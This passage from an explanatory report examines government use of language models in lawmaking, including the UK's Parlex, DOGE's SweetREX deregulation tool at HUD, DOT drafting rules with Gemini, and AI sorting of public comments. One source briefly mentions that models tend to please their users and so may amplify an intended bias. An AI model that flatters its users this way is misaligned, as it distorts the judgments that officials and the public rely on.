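Parlex can also estimate how parliament would react if it debated a new policy tomorrow, according to the government's *Forecasting parliamentary reaction through past debate analysis*. Holyrood's *UK Government to use AI to predict MP response to policy*, published while the tool was in development, reported that it was meant to help ministers prepare a "handling strategy" to get the law through. Ministers could also drop a clause that seems likely to meet opposition, in which case the forecast would have changed the bill before parliament saw it, although no model wrote any of the text.

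A wrong forecast would be hard to notice. If ministers remove a clause because Parlex predicts a revolt, nobody learns whether the revolt would have happened. Past speeches are also an uneven guide to opinion, because some members hardly speak and newly elected ones have no record. The department could test the tool by asking it to predict past debates using only the speeches that came before them.

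Parliaments are developing their own tools. Davies (2026) reports that digital staff in the UK Parliament build them with the people who will use them. She recommends that the heads of parliamentary administrations, to whom her paper is addressed, concentrate on governance and evaluation. The French results suggest that she is right about evaluation, since even a published test with ten expert raters did not answer the most important questions.

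### The case for AI-assisted lawmaking

Schneier and Sanders don't think the Emirati plan is necessarily bad. They approve of using AI to develop ideas and put them into words, as Rosário did, although they think he should have told the council before the vote that he had used it. They also point out that people make serious drafting mistakes. In 2015 a typing error in a 900-page law nearly brought down the US health care reforms, but the Supreme Court excused it.

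The shortage of legislative staff is probably the strongest argument for drafting bills with language models. Few legislators have enough staff to research every bill, and many have relied on interns or lobbyists for drafts. Schneier and Sanders mention lobbyists only in passing, but a legislator who can get a decent draft in an afternoon has less need to accept one from an industry group. That helps only if the language model doesn't repeat what it learned from the industry's own model bills. Someone also has to check the draft, and an understaffed office lacks the time to do so.

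The need for consistent laws is a good reason to use AI for searching and checking. The UAE's General Secretariat complains of a growing number of regulations that repeat or overlap one another, and no official can remember them all. If a tool flags two provisions as conflicting, a lawyer can read both and decide, which is much easier than verifying that a new 40-page draft contains the right exceptions.

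Schneier and Sanders are mainly worried about power. They expect AI to give the UAE's rulers new ways to write and enforce the policies those rulers already want. The UAE is a federation of monarchies, and the public doesn't directly elect its legislators. The white paper promises human control, but that doesn't answer the objection, because the rulers are the humans in control.

They also warn that AI makes complicated laws easier to write. A government could draft separate rules for thousands of special cases and hide favours among them. The political scientist Amy McKay calls such loopholes "microlegislation". An exemption for warehouses of a certain size in a certain district may look like a technical detail even if only one company owns such a warehouse. Lobbyists already write clauses like this by hand, but a model could produce far more of them than anyone has time to read.

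The same technology could give more people a say in legislation. Schneier and Sanders consider the most promising part of the Emirati plan to be its platforms where residents can comment on legislation. They cite experiments in Kentucky, Massachusetts, Scotland, Taiwan and elsewhere that use AI to help governments listen to the public. Whether residents gain any influence will depend on what officials do with the comments, and officials could easily ignore an unwelcome complaint if a summary left it out.

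## Models that select existing regulations for deletion

The Emirati system is meant to find faults in the law and propose amendments. In 2025 a team from DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, built a narrower tool to go through existing regulations and recommend text to delete. The team tried it at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) and presented it to HUD's staff as an "AI solution for regulation extermination". It named the tool SweetREX after Christopher Sweet, who had joined DOGE as a third-year student at the University of Chicago.

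Democracy Forward, a legal group that opposes much of the administration's agenda, obtained the team's slides and instructions through freedom of information requests. The released file, HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*, covers the process from the first reading of a regulation to the final rule. The Washington Post had already described the project in July 2025 under the name DOGE AI Deregulation Decision Tool. *DOGE Builds AI Tool In Attempt To Eliminate 50% of US Government* (JL, 2025) reposts that article.

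The trial began in the spring of 2025. On 18 April some of HUD's public housing staff received an email saying that a DOGE team would be learning how AI could compare all of their regulations with the underlying statutes. By late May Scott Langmack, a DOGE member from a property technology startup, was forwarding spreadsheets of proposed deletions and a guide for reviewers, according to Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions*. Skerry's *Trump’s AI-ification of the Rulemaking Process* notes that the tool was still in development that August. HUD's staff were therefore probably working with an early version.

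### From a spreadsheet row to a final rule

The documents describe roughly this sequence:

1. The tool takes one section of a regulation, along with the statutes that the regulation cites as its legal authority.
2. The model fills in one row of a spreadsheet for that section. The row contains a finding, yes or no, on whether a statute requires the section, an explanation, and any individual clauses to delete.
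3. Policy staff respond to the finding with "agree", "disagree" or "exclude". They can add clauses to the deletions or rescue clauses from them, and they recommend which kind of rule to issue.
4. Lawyers upload the finished spreadsheet. The tool returns a marked-up copy of the regulation, a proposed rule and a direct final rule.
5. Lawyers edit these drafts and send them to OIRA for White House review.
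6. After the public has commented, the tool sorts the comments into groups that make the same argument and drafts responses. Staff choose which arguments belong in the final rule.
7. The tool drafts the final rule and emails it to the user within a few minutes, and staff edit it.

The software was also meant to revise older agency notices that the deletions had made out of date. Descriptions of the process differ in places. In one chart, staff draft the final rule themselves, while another slide schedules the automatic draft for September. Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026) reports that officials also planned to have the software write new federal statutes.

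Staff could use "exclude" to take a section out of the exercise, for instance because another rulemaking already covered it or the agency had originally negotiated it with the affected groups. They could also request small changes to the surviving text, such as replacing "Director" with "Secretary" after deleting the section that defined the Director's role. The team treated a substantive rewrite as a last resort, to be handled separately, so an official who thought a regulation was sound but badly written had no easy way to improve it within the tool.

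Step 4 always generates both a proposed rule and a direct final rule, because the second draft takes hardly any extra effort. Following the usual practice, the guide instructs reviewers to choose the proposed rule if a deletion might be controversial. But a lawyer who already has both drafts is a little more tempted to choose the direct final rule, which has a shorter procedure.

The model also includes in its drafts the explanations that staff enter in the spreadsheet, so the guide suggests writing them as one would to a co-worker. If a reviewer writes "Program ended in 2011, no longer needed", the model can expand it into the formal justification that the public reads. This is convenient when the reason is accurate, but when the reason is thin, the justification may suggest far more analysis than anyone did. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*,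 reports concern that AI could make such decisions harder to explain and defend.

### Deletion as the default

The guide instructs staff to treat the proposed deletions as "the default case" and to record any disagreement. Their required next step depends on both the tool's finding and their own view.

| Tool's finding | What staff want | Explanation expected | Next task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not required by statute | Delete the section | None | Policy review of the section is essentially over |
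| Not required by statute | Keep the section | About 3 to 4 sentences | Look for clauses to delete |
| Required by statute | Delete the section | About 1 sentence | Policy review of the section is essentially over |
| Required by statute | Keep the section | None | Look for clauses to delete |

Writing a few extra sentences is little work for one section, but it adds up over several hundred. Under the guide, the explanation for keeping a section should ideally show that its core subject is essential to the agency's mission, its statutory obligations or the integrity of a program. Showing that the section is useful to tenants might not be enough. The guide sets no comparable standard for the one sentence in favour of deletion.

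The last column of the table may matter more than the length of the explanations. Once staff agree to delete a section, they are nearly finished with it. If they keep it, they have to go through it again clause by clause, even when the tool identified it as required by statute. Only "exclude" takes a section out of the process without this second search. Staff can therefore save time by agreeing to deletions, whatever they think of the regulation.

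There is a reasonable case for making deletion the default. Agencies have few incentives to remove old rules, and officials who run a program may defend every clause out of habit. Requiring them to justify what they keep could expose rules that survive only because nobody has looked at them for thirty years. But a mistaken deletion can also deprive people of money or protection, so the same reasoning would support requiring an explanation for deletions too. The team required one only for keeping a rule, which made it easier to delete a rule by mistake than to keep one by mistake.

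### Nine criteria

The tool's first question is whether a statute requires a section, but statutes often permit an agency to do something without requiring it. For example, a statute might entitle tenants to "reasonable notice" of an inspection, and HUD might set the notice at 48 hours. A strict reader could mark that number as not required, because the statute requires only reasonable notice. But the number is lawful if the statute leaves the choice to HUD, and without it tenants and landlords would have to argue about what is reasonable.

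The DOGE team also gave the model nine criteria for deciding what to flag. It derived them from Executive Order 14219, in which President Trump told agencies to rescind regulations they consider unlawful, and from *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision under which courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The criteria target a regulation that:

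1. lacks a clear basis in the best reading of the statute;
2. raises serious constitutional concerns;
3. rests on an unlawful delegation of legislative power;
4. addresses a major social, political or economic issue without clear authority;
5. imposes significant costs on private parties that appear to outweigh the public benefits;
6. unjustifiably impedes innovation, economic development or similar interests;
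7. places undue burdens on small businesses or private enterprises;
8. merely restates the statute;
9. uses racial classifications or treats people differently by race, whatever the intent.

The first four are hard legal questions on which judges disagree. A former Labor Department employee quoted in FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* thinks a language model cannot make reasoned judgments about the first. *Loper Bright* describes only vaguely how Congress may leave a decision to an agency, and the best reading of a statute may be that Congress did so.

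Criteria 5 to 7 are questions of policy, and the team describes them that way. They contain the list's clearest objective, which is to reduce costs and restrictions for businesses. Criterion 5 weighs public benefits against costs, but no criterion covers a rule that protects too few tenants or has become too weak. A tool built on this list can therefore only recommend that HUD do less.

A section that goes beyond the statute may fail criterion 1, while one that keeps strictly to the statute's words may fail criterion 8. To pass both, a section has to add detail that the statute clearly supports. Deleting sections that only repeat the statute usually does little legal harm, since the statute still applies, but small landlords who look up their duties in HUD's regulations would have to find some of them elsewhere.

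The team described its instructions to the model as more than 8,000 words of "prompt engineering". HUD released the nine criteria but not the full prompts. It also withheld the body of a slide headed "Establishing a High Threshold for Compliance". The heading suggests that the prompts make it hard for a regulation to pass, but it doesn't show how hard, or what the model should do when it is unsure. According to a Fast Feed copy of a WIRED article, HUD withheld more than 100 documents on its use of AI, including several prompts.

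### Whose aims these are

Officials chose these aims. The executive order set the policy, DOGE's staff turned it into criteria and prompts, and the guide made deletion the default. SweetREX is therefore no evidence that language models tend towards deregulation on their own, and a similar team could write criteria that favour stricter rules.

A person familiar with the documents raised with FedScoop the tendency of models to please their users, which could make the slant stronger than the criteria require. A careful lawyer given the same list might reject half of the possible deletions as too speculative, while a model might find some argument for nearly all of them. The preference would still come from the officials, but the model would apply it more widely than the lawyer would.

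The model's own tendencies can affect the results more in criteria 5 to 7. The team's slide on inputs lists statutory texts, but no economic studies or the agency's original reasons for issuing the rule. Unless the model receives such material in another way, it has to judge whether a rule's costs outweigh its benefits from the rule's wording and what its training data contained about similar rules. Two models with the same prompts might therefore flag different sections. HUD could test for this, but outsiders can't while the prompts are secret.

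### How many hours the tool would save

DOGE promised HUD that the tool would save 93 percent of the work. One slide breaks down the hours that legal staff spend on an average regulatory section.

| Task | Hours without the tool | Hours with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Draft the proposed or direct final rule | 10 | 0.5 |
| Analyse and answer 100,000 or more comments | 10 | 0.2 |
| Draft the final rule | 10 | 0.5 |
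| Total | 30 | 1.2 |

The slide's headline figure of 93 percent probably also covers policy staff, since cutting 30 hours to 1.2 would save 96 percent. FedScoop gives totals of 36 hours without the tool and 2.4 hours with it, a reduction of 93.3 percent. The Post's account of a separate presentation also supports the 36-hour total, because DOGE estimated that removing 100,000 regulations by the existing method would take 3.6 million hours, or 36 hours each. FedScoop presents the 36 hours as the time needed to review comments, but they are more likely the total for the whole process.

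The percentage is probably calculated correctly, but the hours used to calculate it are doubtful. Reading 100,000 comments in 10 hours would require reading almost three every second. The former Labor Department employee called DOGE's assumptions "wildly incorrect" and said that reviewing comments often took weeks, even for rules the department wanted to finish quickly. However, the figures are averages per section, and one rule can cover many sections. If a rule deleted 50 sections at once, 10 hours for each would give staff 500 hours to read the comments, which would still be quick but not absurd.

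If staff now spend 200 hours on comments, DOGE underestimated the present workload, but a tool that did the job in an hour would also save more than DOGE claimed. The weak point of the estimate is the 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes, left for people. In that time a lawyer could read the headings of the argument groups and perhaps a few sample comments, but could hardly check whether an important objection was in the wrong group or in none.

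DOGE's estimates of the money saved are even rougher. Thubron reports in *DOGE's AI tool misreads law, still tasked with deleting half of US* that the presentation put the cost of complying with federal regulations at $3.1 trillion a year and the saving from deleting half of them at $1.5 trillion. That amounts to assuming that the two halves cost about the same. But the costs of regulations vary enormously, so a program could delete thousands of obsolete sections and save very little. According to the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank that the Post cites, nearly all of the administration's measured savings by July 2025 came from repealing a single rule on what businesses must report about their owners.

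### What happened at HUD and the consumer finance bureau

In its presentation of 1 July 2025, DOGE gave two examples of the tool's success. It said the tool had completed "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" at HUD in under two weeks, and had written "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises banks and lenders.

Reporting by the Post partly supports the HUD example. Citing three employees and internal documents, it confirmed that an AI tool had recently reviewed hundreds and perhaps more than 1,000 lines of regulations and suggested edits or deletions. Each line of the spreadsheet is a section, so this count and the figure of 1,083 may well refer to the same thing. It is less clear that these were "decisions", because a HUD spokesperson said that the agency had completed no decisions on using AI to cut regulations and that the process was "far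 from final". The simplest reading is that the model produced 1,083 findings and staff had responded to some or all of them.

The speed is plausible for producing the findings but less plausible for a careful human review. Subtracting the lawyers' hours from the totals for all staff leaves 1.2 hours of policy work per section. At that rate, 1,083 sections would occupy 16 people full time for two weeks. HUD might have found that many people, but the documents don't record how long anyone spent.

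The claim about the consumer finance bureau has much weaker support. The bureau did not answer the Post's questions, and the newspaper could not independently confirm that the bureau used AI. Thubron repeats the claim as fact without enough evidence. Even if it is true, the total behind "100%" is unknown and could be as small as three short notices, and "deregulations" could mean internal drafts or published rules.

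### The tool's misreadings of the law

One HUD employee who took part in the review told the Post that the tool had made several errors. In some places it reported that a regulation went beyond the statute when, according to the employee, "the AI read the language wrong" and the regulation was correct. This is a single anonymous account without the disputed passages, so it can't show how common such mistakes were. They would not be surprising, though, because statutes are full of cross-references and a model can easily overlook that one subsection changes the meaning of another.

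The model may make mistakes even when it reads its material correctly. The tool works from the statutes that a regulation cites as its authority, and these citations may be incomplete or out of date. If a statute that the regulation doesn't cite requires a section, the model could conclude that no law does. Staff would also find this mistake hard to catch. When the tool finds that a section is required, it can point to the provision that requires it, which a lawyer can quickly read. To check a finding that nothing requires the section, the lawyer has to search other statutes.

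Even if the tool's errors are random and reviewers intend no bias, the review process can skew the results toward deletion. Suppose the tool wrongly marks 50 sections as not required and another 50 as required. Busy staff might correct only 25 of the first group, because each correction takes a paragraph and leads to more work, but 40 of the second, because each takes one sentence and ends the review. HUD would then delete 25 sections that the law requires and mistakenly keep only 10 that it does not.

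Much therefore depends on HUD's lawyers, and the department was losing them. Revolving Door Project's *DOGE* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of June 2025 that HUD's legal office had lost 39 percent of its staff, including many managing attorneys. About 2,300 of the department's employees had accepted an offer to resign in April. The shortage also explains some of the tool's appeal. A person involved in the deregulation effort told the Post that the White House wanted faster results but agencies lacked the staff and time to write the notices. Automatic drafts are more useful to a department that is short of staff, but it also has fewer people to correct them.

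### Which deletions reached the public

DOGE wanted agencies to finish their lists by 1 September 2025 and the government to remove about 100,000 of some 200,000 federal regulations by 20 January 2026. Its presentation had already sorted all regulations into three groups: 38 percent that statutes require, 12 percent that they don't require but agencies need, and 50 percent that nobody needs. The Post could not establish where these percentages came from. DOGE may have extrapolated them from the HUD trial, but at the time most agencies had not begun to review their rules. A target of half is likely to influence how many regulations the reviews find unnecessary.

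The White House was more cautious in public, saying that it had approved no single plan. In July 2026, almost six months after the deadline, its regulatory plan for the year targeted 702 rules, according to *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations in push to save* (Revell, 2026). That number isn't directly comparable with DOGE's figure of 100,000, because DOGE seems to have counted sections and a single rule can delete many of them. But the 702 rules would have to delete an average of 142 sections each to reach 100,000, and most of the rules were still only planned.

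The 2026 plan also projects savings of $1.5 trillion, but unlike DOGE's figure, this one is probably not annual. The White House budget office (OMB), which oversees the deregulation program, states costs and savings as present values in its *Final Accounting for Fiscal Year 2025 under EO 14192*, meaning that one sum stands for all future years. If the new plan uses the same method, its projected savings per year are much smaller than DOGE's.

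Nobody has publicly identified a published deletion that began as a SweetREX recommendation. A person familiar with the released documents told FedScoop that neither those documents nor the Federal Register shows whether HUD has written or rescinded any rule based on the tool's recommendations. HUD's inventory of AI uses doesn't list SweetREX, and the department did not respond when FedScoop asked whether it had deployed the tool. It is therefore impossible to count how many of the tool's recommended deletions, if any, HUD has published or withdrawn, or how many have been challenged in court.

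HUD has proposed deletions that fit the criteria. One, which could fall under criterion 9, on race, would remove its rule on disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act. The rule makes some housing practices unlawful because of their discriminatory effect, even without intent to discriminate. Mondaq's *HUD Proposes To Remove Its Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Rule* reports that the public could comment until 13 February 2026. A separate executive order had already told agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, and insurers had been fighting the rule in court since 2013. HUD therefore had ample reason to pick this rule without a model's help, and nothing published shows that a model helped pick it.

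There is better evidence that the approach outlived DOGE's trial at HUD. Langmack now describes himself on LinkedIn as executive director of deregulation AI at the White House budget office, according to the WIRED article. Democracy Forward reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs released records confirming that it used AI to repeal guidance documents. In a February 2025 guide, the General Services Administration, which manages federal offices and purchasing, called on agencies to use AI to sort their documents by the administration's priorities. These records show that officials elsewhere wanted or used similar methods, but not that they used SweetREX.

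### Narrower reviews in Ohio and Virginia

Automated searches for outdated rules began well before DOGE. In 2020, the Department of Health and Human Services used an AI tool to find archaic language, defunct provisions and outdated terms in its regulations. A reviewer can check such findings fairly easily, for example by looking up whether an office still exists. It is harder to settle whether a rule impedes innovation, because people can keep disagreeing about that indefinitely.

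Ohio has used a similar tool to search its administrative code for obsolete and duplicate requirements, such as forms that people must file in person. State officials credit it with helping to remove about 2.2 million words. Word count is a rather crude measure of deregulation, because deleting a 5,000-word copy of a standard that still applies changes nobody's duties, while deleting the word "not" can reverse them. The SweetREX team also advertised their tool's ability to measure deletions by word count.

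In July 2025, Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin signed an executive order for an AI review of the state's regulations and guidance documents. The review was meant to find contradictions between regulations and statutes, redundant rules and needlessly complicated wording. When he announced the order, Youngkin said that agencies had already streamlined 26.8 percent of their regulatory requirements and cut 48 percent of the words in their guidance documents. Agencies made those reductions before the AI review began, so the figures are not evidence of how well it works.

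Politicians in both states had also set targets for reducing regulation, independently of any tool. Virginia aimed to cut requirements by 25 percent, and a 2022 Ohio law required agencies to remove 30 percent of their regulatory restrictions by mid-2025. An official who is behind on such a target has a reason to accept a doubtful suggestion from the software, even if the software looks only for duplicates and the agency's instructions never mention deletion as a default.

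## Models that draft new US rules and sort public comments

The Department of Transportation (DOT) plans to have a language model write proposals for new and revised rules, whereas HUD's trial dealt with existing ones. DOT's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains carrying toxic chemicals. Several other agencies use or test models later in the process, when staff review public comments on a proposed rule.

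### The demonstration at the Department of Transportation

In December 2025, more than 100 employees of the US Department of Transportation, including division heads and senior lawyers, attended a demonstration of the department's version of Google's Gemini. ProPublica revealed the department's plan to use Gemini to draft regulations the following month, based on department records and interviews with six employees. One attendee recalled the presenter claiming that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations and staff could do the rest. Two remembered him saying that it could generate a proposed rule in minutes or even seconds.

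To show this, the presenter asked the audience for a topic, typed some keywords into Gemini and got back a document that looked like a Notice of Proposed Rulemaking. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of rules in force. That text eventually binds people, while the rest of a notice is mainly the preamble, which explains and justifies the proposal.

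A few keywords also don't specify the rule's aim. Someone who types "trailer brake lights" hasn't said whether to tighten or relax the requirements.

The figure of 80 to 90 percent is hard to interpret without the missing text. Preambles are often much longer than the regulatory text, so a model could write 90 percent of the pages and still leave most of the decisions to people. A model could also write only a small part of a rule but make important decisions in it, as with Kolodin's definition of a deepfake.

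According to one employee, the presenter called most of what goes into DOT's preambles "word salad". Some of it is probably repetitive, but preambles also contain evidence that the public can dispute and a court may later examine, so an invented crash statistic there could do damage. Three people at the demonstration said the presenter was not very worried about such mistakes because staff would catch them. One employee took this to mean that their jobs "would be to proofread this machine product".

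### "Good enough"

At a meeting in January 2026, DOT's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said it should take no more than 20 minutes to get a draft rule from Gemini, according to notes that ProPublica reviewed. He said a rule should go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for OIRA's review, in 30 days. Complex rules can now take months or years to write. "We don't even need a very good rule on XYZ," Zerzan said. "We want good enough." He added that the department was "flooding the zone".

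"Good enough" is a sensible standard for a rule that updates the address on a form, but a worrying one for a rule on how often to inspect a pipeline. The notes don't record Zerzan distinguishing between the two.

The 30-day target is also harder to meet than the 20-minute one. After the model has finished, someone still has to check the engineering data, the costs and the legal authority, and a model can't accurately describe an analysis that nobody has done. DOT added to this work in April 2026 when it issued a rule on its own procedures, summarised in National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement*. Each rulemaking must include a cost-benefit analysis or a reasoned explanation of why it doesn't need one. For every new significant regulation, officials must also identify at least ten existing burdens to revoke. These requirements also give DOT more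 documents to write, which makes Gemini more attractive.

Some of the staff at the demonstration were deeply sceptical. They told ProPublica that writing a rule takes expertise in the subject, the statutes and the case law, and that mistakes could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. One called the plan "wildly irresponsible". Mike Horton, DOT's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the department's rules. He said nobody was working on it when he left in August 2025.

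A language model's draft, like an intern's, can be useful if a supervisor has time to correct it. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* likens models to law clerks and junior attorneys, and concludes that an agency should generate only as much text as its staff can properly review. The Department of Transportation seems to be doing the opposite. It wants more drafts, but since Trump returned to office it has had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys.

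Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, thinks agencies should try these tools, but "with a lot of skepticism". She has also warned that "if you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." A lawyer who has to explain why an inspection is due every 1,000 miles may discover while writing that nobody has a reason for that interval, but Gemini would probably write an explanation anyway.

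### How far ahead DOT really is

Zerzan called DOT the "point of the spear" and the first agency fully able to draft rules with AI. Four senior technology officials in the administration told ProPublica they knew of no plan to use AI for rulemaking at other agencies. Two of them doubted that DOT was leading anything, and one said the claim was "very much a marketing thing". HUD had tested automatic drafting months earlier. These doubts concern DOT's place in a wider federal effort and don't settle how much its own staff use Gemini.

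The most concrete evidence of use comes from a DOT employee briefed on the matter, who said the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule. The rule was unpublished at the time, and ProPublica did not name it. Records and several witnesses support the existence of the plan, but this anonymous employee is the only source for its one known product. "Used AI to draft" could also mean anything from tidying the preamble to choosing a safety threshold.

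Since then, DOT does not appear to have identified any published rule as written by Gemini or confirmed what happened to the FAA draft. The department may have abandoned the draft, may still be revising it, or may have published it without mentioning AI.

In July 2026, Deputy Secretary Steven Bradbury told a conference that AI was speeding up rulemaking (Smith, 2026, *DOT Cuts Software Timelines From 18 Months to 18 Weeks Using AI*). He said it was helping staff digest the tens of thousands of comments that complex rules attract. This use is more modest than the one Zerzan described in January, though a single speech is weak evidence that the department changed its plans.

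DOT's *U.S. Department of Transportation Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) gives more detail about the checks. It is dated 26 August 2026 but lists its effective date as "JULY XX", so it isn't clear when it took effect. The policy requires "a qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate AI results that go into a "final DOT action document", a phrase it doesn't define. A final rule presumably counts, but a proposed rule might not, in which case the public could be commenting on text that nobody had validated.

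The policy also has the department delete prompts and outputs after seven days. Employees must first copy anything that counts as an official record into a proper filing system, so a prompt is kept only if they treat it as a record. *Some First Principles* recommends giving reviewers the prompts along with the text, because a leading question can produce a one-sided answer. On Zerzan's timetable, OIRA could receive a draft 30 days after someone had the idea. By then, any unfiled prompt from the first three weeks would be gone, and it would be very difficult to find out whether an official or the model had chosen a particular exemption.

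Some DOT officials want less human involvement in work other than writing rules. FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop* quotes Ankur Saini, a technology chief for several DOT units, as seeing no option for some uses "but for the human to get out of the loop". He was talking about inspections of trucking companies, where an AI agent might request missing documents.

### What other agencies report

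ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* reports that 56 federal agencies listed 3,611 uses in their published AI inventories for 2025, more than double the previous year's total. The count is a poor guide to how many rules a model helped write, partly because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* lets agencies report common uses collectively. A lawyer's use of an ordinary chatbot to draft a preamble may therefore be covered only by a general entry. An inventory may also predate some uses. DOT's list of common uses, which it now calls a "Super Intelligence" inventory, covers 1 October to 15 November 2025, before the Gemini demonstration (DOT, 2026).

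The inventories do show that several agencies are interested in rulemaking. The table sets out the main uses.

| Agency | What the tool does | Reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Identifies regulations to rescind and drafts regulatory documents | Listed, stage unclear |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | Judges whether a commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule | In use |
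| DOT | Categorises comments and detects their sentiment | In use |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Region 8 | Summarises comments and drafts responses | Pilot |
| EPA | Finds "substantive material" in comments | Not yet deployed |
| EPA | Ranks scientific studies for staff revising air quality standards | Deployed |

The Treasury tool appears to do much the same job as SweetREX. *Some First Principles* describes it only briefly and does not give the criteria that would determine whether it looks for duplicate rules or for rules that cost businesses money.

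The CDC and DOT entries come from *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026). DOT's tool is "agentic", meaning it can carry out a series of steps without a person prompting each one.

EPA first released its 2025 list of AI use cases in February 2026 and has updated it since, according to the agency's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory*. The list has 82 numbered items, but National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) finds that the agency's practical use of AI is "much more aspirational than real". Most of the commercial tools do routine tasks such as scheduling meetings and comparing documents.

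EPA does not class the Region 8 pilot as "high-impact", a label for riskier uses of AI, because it says the summaries and draft replies are not the "principal basis" for any decision. That is true if staff read the comments themselves and use the summary as an index, but if they read only the summary, it probably is the principal basis. The classification is based on how staff are supposed to use the tool, so it would not change if they became busier and stopped reading the comments.

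The ranking tool can also affect a rule without writing any of it. If staff have time to read 300 studies on air pollution, the tool influences which 300 they read.

### How a sorting program works

People sorted comments long before language models existed. At the July 2026 panel, which Newhouse covered, Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, said that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces into categories.

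DOT has published the code for a prototype that does this by computer. Its researchers built it for comments on Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) rules, which set how far a car maker's fleet must travel on a gallon of fuel. DOT's *CAFE-public-comments* describes a version that uses language models as follows:

1. The program gives a comment to a small model specialised in law and asks whether it is a legal comment, true or false.
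2. If the model answers anything else, the program asks again.
3. If the answer is true, the program labels the comment "legal" and moves on to the next comment.
4. If the answer is false, the program asks Google's Gemma 2 model about the next category. The other categories are compliance, economics and technology.
5. If no category fits, the comment becomes "other/unknown".

The researchers adopted this sequence because other ways of prompting gave inconsistent results. But under it each comment gets only one label, and the order of the questions matters. If a car maker argued that a standard exceeds DOT's authority and that DOT counted the cost of batteries twice, the program would probably label the comment "legal" and never reach the economics question. The economists could then miss the mistake in their figures.

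The researchers also built a version that handles this better without using a language model. It splits a comment into passages and labels each one, so the two arguments can go to different people. It also checks each label against a list of keywords and can refer the passage to a person when the two don't match. DOT describes the work as an experiment, not its current method, and says it doesn't intend to remove people from the process.

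### How sorting can change a rule

A single comment shows where sorting can go wrong. Suppose the Department of Transportation proposes to let freight railways inspect their brakes half as often. An engineer writes that she supports the change except in extreme cold, when a common type of valve leaks. Several thousand other people send copies of a letter calling the proposal unsafe.

The first step is to group the comments. A model may reasonably put the engineer's comment with the letters, under "safety concerns". If the summary of that group describes only the most common argument, it will leave out the valve.

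Labelling comments as support, oppose or neutral can also hide her point. The engineer is labelled a supporter even though she has asked for a change to the rule, and staff looking for problems may read the opponents first. An agency can count supporters to gauge how popular its proposal is, but rulemaking is not a vote, and one person with a good argument may matter more than several thousand with a weak one.

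Staff must then decide which arguments are significant enough to need an answer. With the tool that HUD (2026) tested, lawyers choose from the model's groups of arguments, so they are unlikely to select an argument that the model left out. EPA's planned search for "substantive material" would come even earlier, and a comment that the tool failed to flag might get no further attention.

Finally, the model drafts the reply. It might write that some commenters raised concerns about safety and that the agency considers its existing standards adequate. This answers the form letters but not the engineer's argument. The final rule then has no exception for cold weather, although no official considered the argument and rejected it.

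The exception in this example is missing because of an error, but officials could get the same result deliberately. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of advocacy groups, warned on the July panel that an agency could tell a model to ignore every comment that mentions race, gender or discriminatory effects. He pointed to DOGE staff who in 2025 had ChatGPT judge, in fewer than 120 characters each, whether humanities grants were related to diversity programmes that officials wanted to cut. Walter gave no example of an agency filtering comments this way. If one did, the filtering would serve the officials' own aim, but that aim would be much harder to see than if they had publicly decided to reject those comments.

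A model could also have an unintended bias. It might label a law firm's polished letter as substantive and a truck driver's badly spelled one as mere opinion, as tired staff might too. An agency could test for this by writing the same argument in both styles and checking whether the label changes.

### How accurate the sorting is

The agencies do not seem to have published error rates for any of these tools. DOT's page on the fuel economy prototype names the best of the eight conventional methods the researchers tried but gives no scores. It leaves the comparison with expected results to human quality control. The French finance ministry at least had experts rate its summaries of amendments before it published them.

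A single accuracy figure would reveal little about whether a tool catches the comments that matter most. Suppose 20,000 people comment on a rule and 20 of them raise a point that the agency must answer. A tool that sorts 99 percent of the comments correctly still makes 200 mistakes, which could include all 20. A spot check might not reveal this, because a random sample of 500 comments has only about a 40 percent chance of including any of the 20.

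*Some First Principles* suggests two better tests. An agency could run the tool on an old rulemaking and compare the results with its staff's original analysis. For a new rule, staff could pick out comments they consider significant and check whether the tool's summary includes them. The second test takes more work, because staff have to find those comments without the tool, but it measures whether the tool misses significant comments, the mistake most likely to get a rule struck down in court.

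Testing the results is even more important because asking a model to explain its output is unlikely to help. Hans van Oostrom, who directs an AI centre at the University of Florida, told Lee that people generally can't understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions.

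## Court rulings and policy papers written with language models

An agency normally publishes a proposed rule and waits for comments, but a court ruling usually takes effect without the parties having seen a draft, so outsiders have less chance to catch mistakes beforehand. Since 2023, judges in Colombia and the United States have openly quoted chatbots in their opinions, and staff working for two other US judges have let a chatbot's errors into rulings. Governments have also published policy papers that cite nonexistent studies.

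### Four questions in Cartagena

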